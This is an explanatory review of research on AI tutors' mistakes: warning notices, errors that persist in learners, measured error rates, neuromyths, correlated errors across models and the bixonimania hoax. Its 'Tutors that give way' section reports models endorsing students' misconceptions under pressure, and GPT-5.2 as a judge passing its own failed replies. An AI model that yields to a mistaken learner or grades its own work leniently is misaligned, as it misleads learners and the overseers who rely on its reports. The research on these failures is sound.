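Telling learners that the tutor can be wrong is easy, and many chatbots already display a notice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such measures, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three things that a notice might change: whether users doubt an answer, whether they try to verify it, and whether they end up relying on it. Any of these may change without the others. A student might doubt an answer but use it anyway because the homework is due, or check it against a website that repeats the same myth.

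*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early classroom test at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The researchers gave 199 computer science students a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment about databases. Students first answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, even though the researchers had not planted any errors. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

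Sycophancy may have contributed. One of the options was "None of these", and students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct, which a sycophantic model is likely to confirm.

The tutor ended its replies to some students with a reminder to double-check. These students lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw reminders also wrote slightly longer messages, perhaps because they explained their problem more carefully. Some students disliked having to check, and one wanted a guarantee "that any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

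Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort safeguard but warn that their effect may wear off. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they read.

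Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The rest read only that they should pay attention to its messages. Warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75) but made about as many errors and took about as long as the others.

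Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors, so the trial could not show whether warned pupils were better at spotting mistakes. The school also cancelled some classes, so many pupils missed the final test, and the researchers did not report scores. The extra hints may not be a good sign, because a pupil who doubts a tutor and asks it for another hint is consulting the same source, which may repeat a systematic error.

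*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the statistics experiment that changed the chatbot's style instead of adding a notice. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because the reasoning was easier to follow, but did not lead them to turn to other resources more often. Learners using a second version, which always expressed uncertainty, adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

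A tutor that expresses equal doubt about every answer can lead learners to ignore correct explanations. Suppose it gives 100 answers, five of them wrong. A learner who responds to the doubt by ignoring one answer in five will, on average, avoid one wrong answer and lose 19 correct ones. To do better, the learner needs some indication of which answers to doubt.

More specific help looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read about where an AI tended to fail became better at catching its errors across three tasks. They also report that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to check. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, which is a problem for a tutor because it mostly explains things. However, specific warnings offer no protection against errors that nobody has noticed.

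Schools could also teach pupils to check a chatbot's answers. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li, Liu and colleagues gave a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on chatbot errors at a summer programme in June 2025 and studied 19 of the high-school students who took it. Before the lesson, all 19 said they knew that chatbots could be wrong. Afterwards, they took many more precautions when answering questions about current events, but changed little when looking for sources to support an argument. The group was small and most had already taken a computing course, but the results suggest that pupils who learn to check one kind of answer may not check another.

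### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

A learner who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer might forget it after the chat. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, were the first to test whether people keep making an AI's errors without it. Their participants used a simple rule to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

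Some participants then saw an AI recommendation above each of 60 samples. The recommendation was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The researchers then removed the AI and asked for 25 more diagnoses. On the type of sample the AI had got wrong, people who had used it made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had never had it.

In this experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, as did about 81% of participants in the next one. That later experiment also tested whether working alone first would protect people from the AI's errors, and it did not. Participants made errors on only 7% of the critical samples while sorting 40 samples without help, but on 37% once the AI began advising them. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Li's advice to teach the basics before introducing a chatbot, although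 a few minutes of sorting pictures is much less preparation than a term of statistics.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have learned the AI's pattern, or they may have stopped paying close attention and needed time to start again. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells partly distinguish these explanations. The rule gave no answer for these samples, and the AI had never advised on them, yet people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. Inattention alone would not push people in a particular direction, so at least some of them had probably learned the pattern.

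Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test but first had some participants read a warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table gives error rates on the critical samples. Its last column shows how much of the extra error caused by the AI remained after the AI was removed.

| Participants | With the AI | After its removal | People without AI | Extra error remaining |
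|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | 58% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, then 6% | 32% |

In the first row, for example, the AI added 29 percentage points of error while it was present (35 minus 6) and 13 after it was removed (18 minus 5), so 45% of the effect remained.

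The 2026 results confirm that errors carry over, but the evidence that a warning helps is less clear than the table suggests. After the AI was removed, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped, but the difference between warned and unwarned participants, 15% against 24%, was not significant. Their second experiment provides better evidence. Warned participants made significantly fewer errors than unwarned ones over the whole task, and about half as many after the AI was removed. A warning probably reduces the carry-over, but it is unclear by how much. It did little in either experiment to reduce errors on samples with equal numbers of cells.

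The wording of a warning may also matter. In the first of the 2026 experiments, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples while using it. The error rate was 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither statement. Only the difference between the 13% and 29% groups was significant, and only in the second half of the AI's critical recommendations.

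A different laboratory found a similar effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report that people who judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or happy picked up an AI's bias. When participants saw other people's judgements instead, their bias did not grow.

The carry-over could be larger or smaller in a classroom than in these tasks. Participants knew the correct rule and could see the evidence on the screen, so they had a good chance of resisting the chatbot's errors. A pupil who asks why the seasons change may have no rule to fall back on. But a teacher, a book or a later lesson can contradict a false explanation, whereas nobody corrected the participants between the two phases.

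### Delayed tests and real classrooms

Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people in the long term, but their participants made the unassisted diagnoses in the same session as the assisted ones. The online experiments in 2026 took about 14 minutes. Li's team measured accuracy on practice problems during a study session, and Steinbach and colleagues tested learners around each lesson. None of these experiments shows how many people would still believe an error a month later, let alone as adults.

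*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the longest related study, lasted four weeks. People judged true and false information more accurately while an AI helped them, but when they judged new items without it later in the same session, their accuracy declined from week to week. Regular help may therefore weaken the ability to catch a falsehood alone. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI, so the study did not measure how long a particular mistake persists.

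Delayed testing is practical. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a field experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, where the Khanmigo trial also took place, sat a test one week after practising mathematics with or without AI. The harder problem is ethical, because to learn whether a planted error lasts for a year, researchers would have to teach it to children and leave it uncorrected for that long. Vicente and Matute avoided this problem by inventing a disease, which no participant would ever need to diagnose. But an invented fact also never comes up again in lessons or conversation, so it cannot show how ordinary life reinforces or removes an error.

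The experiments also don't show what happens to AI mistakes over a normal term, when a teacher may correct an error or a classmate may repeat it. The Canadian students and the English primary pupils met AI mistakes at school or university, but the researchers looked only at a single assignment question for the Canadian students and at immediate judgements for the English pupils.

Researchers could study the errors that tutors already make instead of planting new ones. If a tutor explains a topic wrongly in half of its conversations, the pupils who ask about it fall by chance into two similar groups. As long as nobody had known about the error in the meantime, a team with access to the chat logs could test both groups months later and then correct the pupils who had been misled.

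## How often AI tutors err, and whether they repeat known myths

Published measurements of how often AI tutors err differ widely. In one school trial, reviewers found an error in about one message in 700. In a university mock exam, reviewers found errors in one message in 14. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the tutors had to do, what counted as an error and which messages the reviewers read.

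### Five errors in 3,617 messages

The lowest rate comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi on a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The seven-week trial, in May and June 2025, involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got the first multiple-choice question in a unit wrong, 91 of them, chosen at random, saw a pre-written hint, and the other 74 entered a text chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM. When supervised, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor could send, edit or replace it.

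The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, sent 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, equal to 0.14% of all 3,617 drafts. One was in a request for a pupil to show how they had worked out that the "highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2"; the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Three others were mistakes about the exercise or the pupil's answer, such as giving a pupil's choice as "Certain" when it was "Impossible". The fifth was a few stray Chinese characters. None of the five was a false rule that a pupil might apply to other problems.

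After a LearnLM session, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66% of the time, compared with 61% after a session with a human tutor alone, though the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

The error count may be too low because nobody reviewed the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, and a tutor handling several chats at once could have missed a mistake. The true rate is probably still low. Even if tutors had missed nine errors for every one they corrected, it would be only 1.4%. The count also depends on how an error is defined. Tutors made about a third of their edits to improve "factual or contextual clarity", but almost none of those drafts counted as wrong.

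The bigger limitation is that LearnLM's task in the trial was narrow. The platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the likely misconception, and told it to ask one short question at a time and never give the answer. A question like "What's 2x – 10x?" can hardly be false. A general chatbot that writes four paragraphs on the causes of the First World War makes dozens of claims, with no answer sheet and no teacher reading them first. Google and Eedi say the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where many textbook myths are found.

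### Errors that cluster

A tutor that explains has more chances to make mistakes, even when it has the correct answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* covers a mock exam in introductory statistics that 70 students at the University of Munich took in January 2024. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the lecturers' solutions and commented on each student's answers. The researcher who marks the real exam read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. They counted as an error anything that might mislead a first-term student, a much broader standard than in the LearnLM trial, and found errors in 167 comments, or 7%.

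GPT-4 made an error in about 11% of its comments on wrong answers, where students most needed help, compared with 2.6% of its comments on right ones.

The errors were also unevenly distributed. Thirteen of the 38 exercises produced none, while two produced more than a third of the errors. In one of those two, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the previous table and wrongly corrected about half the class. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. The 7% average therefore describes few of the exercises, since GPT-4 was nearly always right on most of them but made a systematic error on two that reached almost half of the students.

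Students would struggle to notice some of the errors. In eight comments, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories don't. The researchers expect subtle errors like these to do more lasting damage than obvious ones, but they did not count how many of the 167 were subtle. The students' opinions would not have revealed the problem, since 93% of those surveyed rated the comments useful.

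In language teaching, feedback can fail without containing a false sentence. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe failures they saw when testing leading models for Oxford University Press. A learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the right one, may have misread the context or may have overlooked the subject of the sentence. Each cause calls for different help, and a tutor that confidently assumes the wrong cause can reinforce the mistake. A tutor can also approve a far too casual job application because its grammar is perfect. Learners, and often their teachers, have trouble spotting such failures. Knight and colleagues tested only single exchanges and give no error rates, so their work is more useful for deciding which failures to count than for estimating how common they are.

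A mathematics tutor can make a similar mistake by praising a right answer that came from flawed reasoning. A pupil may work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that negatives make the answer negative. The result, −3, is correct, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether models detect such reasoning in real answers from Eedi. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 51 of 61 cases, or 84%, but at the rate such answers occur naturally it would raise about four false alarms for each genuine detection. The cases also clustered, with two of the 15 questions accounting for 71% of them, because a common mistake happened to give the right result for the numbers chosen. Using different numbers in those two questions could have prevented most of the problem.

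### Guessing rates are not tutoring error rates

Audits of tutoring take time, so most of them cover models that developers have since replaced. Figures for current models come mainly from quizzes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, and its most quoted result is the "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals to answer)

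Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, so "guessing rate" is a better name for it. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and roughly 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last figure is an estimate based on that model's other scores on the test.

A chatbot's hallucination rate leaves out every question it gets right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of what it tells a child is false. The same test also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 66% of the questions right and has a net score of 48, so it got about 18% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Opus got more questions right,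 but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Even 18% overstates the error rate for ordinary schoolwork, because the test questions are hard. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. If a model knows the answers to a share *a* of its learners' questions and has a guessing rate *g*, its error rate is (1 − a) × g. With a guessing rate of 50%, a model that knows 98% of a school syllabus would be wrong on 1% of questions, and one that knows only 80% of a specialised university course would be wrong on 10%. A developer can lower the error rate by teaching the model more or by training it to admit ignorance, which is more useful in obscure subjects.

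Neither calculation covers diagnosing a pupil's reasoning or answering questions with a false premise. The quiz also can't separate slips from systematic errors, because each model answers each of the 3,000 questions only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A low guessing rate is also little protection against textbook myths, because a model trained on many repetitions of a myth, such as the claim that old window glass flows, will give the myth as its answer instead of declining to answer.

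### Myths stated openly and myths taken for granted

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek (V3) and Gemini (2.0) repeat myths that teachers believe. They used 20 statements about the brain and learning that earlier researchers had put to teachers, including the claims that people use only 10% of their brains and that pupils learn better in their preferred learning style.

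The researchers first asked the models whether each statement was correct. Then, with the help of practising teachers, they rewrote each statement as a request that took the myth for granted. In the request about learning styles, a teacher wanted to raise the achievement of "my visual learners" and asked for ideas for teaching resources. A model passed if its reply gave any hint that the assumption was wrong. Two further versions added either a request for scientific evidence or an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions. The researchers ran every version 14 times on each model, always in a new chat. The table shows how often the models failed to identify the myth.

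| How the myth appeared | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Hidden in a request | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Hidden, with a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Hidden, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

In most earlier surveys, teachers accepted 40–60% of such myths, so all three models did better than teachers when the question was direct. When the myth was hidden, the models missed it about as often as teachers do, or slightly more often. When instructed to correct unsupported assumptions, the models failed less often than on direct questions, which shows they could still identify the myths. The paper is unclear on whether this version also asked for scientific evidence. Asking for evidence alone helped much less, perhaps because a model can find published support for using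 pictures in lessons without mentioning learning styles.

The same thing happened with true statements. The models wrongly rejected 6–17% of them when asked directly, but when a request assumed the opposite of the truth, they did not challenge the falsehood 58–70% of the time.

Some of the failures are open to dispute. For example, the list counts as a myth the idea that rich environments improve the brains of pre-school children, but a reasonable person might defend a version of it. All the models consistently failed on the statement that exercises in coordination can improve literacy, and that item alone accounts for about five of the 26 percentage points in the first row. A reply that ignores a myth is also less harmful than one that teaches it, and the researchers did not record which happened. For learning styles, though, *Myths about the brain* (Leonhardt, 2025) reports that every model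 suggested visual materials without objecting, which a teacher would naturally take as agreement.

No teachers answered the disguised requests, so it is unknown whether they would have done better than the models. A teacher who hears a colleague mention "visual learners" may well recommend a good set of diagrams without questioning the idea.

A teacher who believes the myth has no reason to add the instruction that worked, so in practice the developer would have to build it in. The instruction may also lead a model to "correct" something true. The experiment could not measure how often this would happen, because every request contained a false assumption, but the false alarms Imran and Bulathwela reported suggest that it could be a real problem.

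*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) likewise finds that models endorse fewer myths than people do. It draws on a well-known book of myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. Nobody appears to have repeated either test on the leading models of late 2026, or measured how often those models give the textbook version of the Genovese murder or the wrong definition of statistical significance.

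### Tutors that give way

Learners can also sway a tutor on questions that don't involve myths. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) asked five OpenAI models questions in a simulated classroom. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by up to the same amount when the student mentioned the right one. The effect was larger in smaller models, which are cheaper to run for a whole school system.

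Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested what happens when a student argues back, rather than only mentioning an answer as the students above did. They had one language model write misconceptions in six subjects and another check them, which produced 360 usable cases. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes for agreement and the tutor replies again. Only the second reply is scored, and it fails if the tutor endorses the misconception or blurs the correction so much that the student could miss it. A correction can be warm or tactful and still pass.

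The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 2,270 conversations each. Both gave way in 14% of them, but to different kinds of pressure:

| What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't apply | 8% | 18% |
| Says that their notes or teacher agree with them | 17% | 15% |
| Pleads not to be told they are wrong | 18% | 9% |

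Some results were much worse than the averages. Claude gave way to jargon in 30% of the chemistry conversations, and GPT-5.2 gave way to pleading in 29% of the economics conversations. How confident the student sounded had little effect on GPT-5.2.

Judging whether a tutor had given way was difficult. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 passed all its own replies, including 322 that the final count classed as failures. If OpenAI had relied on that judge alone, it would have measured a failure rate of zero. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more lenient about what counts as a correction. Favouritism was probably not the main reason, because it also passed nearly all of Claude's failures.

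The two researchers settled the 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and classed 520 of them as failures. They also checked 98 cases on which the judges agreed, and changed ten from a pass to a failure. If the same proportion holds for the unchecked cases, the true failure rate is about 23%, although a sample of 98 makes this estimate very uncertain. However, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in the same paper that this behaviour is a safety problem, and no outside teacher reviewed their labels. A more forgiving reader might see some of the failures as kindness to an upset pupil.

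The 14% comes from conversations designed to make a tutor give way, so it is not an estimate for ordinary lessons, where most pupils accept a correction or stop replying. The students were also invented, and Kasneci and Kasneci did not measure whether real students would leave with a stronger misconception. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may give way less or more often.

### Fewer errors than books, or errors that are harder to see

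An optimist can make a good case from these results. Reviewers found almost no errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, and in 2025 free chatbots already rejected more myths than teachers did. Only a very poor tutor would get statistical significance wrong as often as psychology textbooks do. Few schools could have learned as much about their human teachers, since nobody checks that many of a teacher's statements in class. If AI tutors replace a worse source, pupils will end up with fewer false beliefs even though the tutors still make mistakes.

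A pessimist can accept all of this and still worry about the errors that remain. They cluster on particular exercises and are most likely when the learner already has the wrong idea. They also look like good teaching, because a tutor can sound patient when it gives in to a mistaken learner and helpful when it supplies worksheets for visual learners. A pupil who has had hundreds of correct replies has little reason to check the next one, and even learners paid to report a chatbot's planted errors caught few of them.

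The evidence supports optimism about how many errors AI tutors make, at least in mathematics and on questions that don't assume an answer, but pessimism about which errors survive. A trainee teacher who asks whether learning styles are real will probably get a better answer from a chatbot than from colleagues. But if the trainee asks for a lesson plan based on learning styles, the chatbot may write one without challenging the idea.

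The kind of supervision used in the LearnLM trial would not fix that. A teacher who reads every draft will correct a wrong common factor, but most primary teachers in the survey Sparks describes believed in learning styles, and a supervisor who shares that belief will approve the message.

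## Errors shared between AI models or copied back into published text

A pupil who doubts an AI tutor's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question within seconds. This protects the pupil only if the two models tend to make different mistakes, as teachers in different classrooms often do. But models from different companies were trained on much of the same text.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

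In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets to measure how much models' mistakes overlap. Two came from public leaderboards that compare models on standard tests. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

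Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. In the CV task, the models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

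Switching to another developer helps only a little. On questions that two models both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on HELM, other things being equal. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option on about 60% of these questions, compared with about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

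These percentages leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong, so a learner can't use them to tell how often a second model will confirm an error. Suppose a tutor and a second chatbot each answer 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and 50 of those questions are ones they both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50, the second chatbot confirms 30 of the tutor's errors and disagrees with the other 70. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer to about three.

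Checking the tutor's answer against a second model is still worthwhile. In this example, the tutor is wrong 10% of the time, but an answer that both models give is wrong only 3.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 0.4%. When the models disagree, the learner learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

If schools or developers use one model to mark another's work, the marker may miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

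### Correlated forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already settled, and each model estimated how likely each event had been. Spiro defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a forecast of 0.8 for an event that never happened has an error of +0.8.

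A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The three pairs of models averaged 0.77. Squaring this gives 0.59, so one model's errors account for about 59% of the variation in another's. Anyone who averages the three forecasts gains little from having three. The equivalent number of independent forecasters is:

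3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Spiro puts it at 1.3. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation.

Part of the correlation would appear between any two forecasters, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors and a correlation of 1 without sharing any bias about the events. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier paper, not from the same 568 questions.

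The developers have since replaced all three models, and the models on the two leaderboards are also old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if it is still true that the errors of more accurate models match more often, the mistakes that remain may overlap more than before.

### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that findings like these depend on a baseline, which is how much the analyst expects independent models to agree. Researchers use "monoculture" to describe AI models that agree more than this baseline. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

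If two models each got 80 of 100 questions right and their successes were unrelated, they would both succeed or both fail on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if 80 of the questions were easy and the other 20 were beyond any current model, both models would get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, even if their developers had never shared any text or code.

Jo and colleagues built difficulty into the baseline with a method from educational testing called item response theory:

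P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, and *a* is how strongly ability affects success on it. Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could also allow for a wrong option that nearly every model tends to choose. They then subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated.

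On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But this doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of the models they were studying. If all of those models share a blind spot, the method will classify the questions it affects as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, and their excess agreement became visible only as the researchers added other companies' models to the pool. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

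The results from the Hugging Face data were clearer. Its models, most of which anyone can download, fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who built them than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

This dispute matters less to the pupil than to the developer. A second chatbot that repeats the tutor's mistake misleads the pupil equally whether the question was hard or the training text was the same, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a mathematical study of simple yes-or-no classifiers, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate two causes of error. Training again on the same data may avoid an error that arose by chance during training, but if the data contained nothing about the subject, every model trained on them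 has the same gap.

Suppose a subject makes up one in 10,000 possible training examples. A random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and if it does, a hundred models trained on that sample would all have seen nothing about the subject. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 46,000 examples. Textbook myths are worse than gaps because the shared text gives the models a wrong answer.

### Looking for AI errors in expert forecasts

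If many people consult models that lean the same way, their own judgements may start to lean that way too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community had moved towards the three later models' forecasts.

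The community's forecast had moved towards the models' forecast, but the models' forecast contained information about the true outcome, and a community that learns more over time will move towards the truth even without AI. After Spiro allowed for this, the estimated influence was 2.3% of the gap between the models and the community (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). If the models' forecast was 40 percentage points higher than the community's, this would be a shift of about 0.9 points towards the models, with an interval from about one point away from them to about three points towards them.

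The study had only 23% power, so even if an influence of the estimated size existed, a study like this would miss it more than three times in four. The interval is still evidence against a large effect, such as forecasters moving a quarter of the way towards the models. Spiro calculates that reliably detecting an effect of the estimated size would take about 500 questions.

Even a larger sample would provide little evidence about pupils. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three tested models existed, so the study could capture only the influence of an early ChatGPT that happened to lean the same way as those models. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had good reason to trust themselves, unlike a 12-year-old asking about the seasons.

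Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models later did. The comparison covers only five areas, but it fits the idea that models learn human biases from what people write, as they seem to have done with learning styles.

### An eye disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students how text on the web becomes a chatbot's answer. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that she and her team published two blog posts in early 2024 and two preprints, papers put online before peer review.

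A careful reader would have noticed that the preprints were fake. The name of the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), posted on 26 April, claims 92% accuracy in detecting the disease from photographs, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial on 50 "made-up individuals", funded by a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The wavelengths it gives for "blue light" run from green to red.

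Chatbots were presenting the disease as real by the end of April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested more likely causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She says they suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

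She designed the experiment around training data, but the speed of the result suggests that web search played a part. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that repeats a claim within weeks has probably found it online while answering.

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients in India with dark skin around their eyes. The darkening was worse in patients who spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint.

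Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the paper came out. NDTV presents the citation as a sign that researchers were relying on AI-generated references. But Banchhor and colleagues could equally have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids, or copied the reference without reading the paper, as authors did long before chatbots. The invented disease appeared in both chatbot answers and a journal, but nobody has shown that it passed from one to the other.

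Removing it took almost two years. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 after enquiries from the journal *Nature*, which published an article about the experiment on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the trial report by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the other preprint.

Later versions of the chatbots gave mixed answers. Futurism reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later described it as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. According to NDTV, chatbots changed their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. A correct answer today is weak evidence of better judgement, because a chatbot with web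 search can now find many articles explaining the hoax. A fairer test would use a new made-up disease that nobody has exposed.

Bixonimania was also an unusually easy falsehood to spread, because nobody had used the word before and no web page contradicted it. A new false claim about the seasons would be outnumbered by thousands of correct explanations. The experiment is therefore most relevant to obscure subjects, where a model or search engine may find only a handful of pages.

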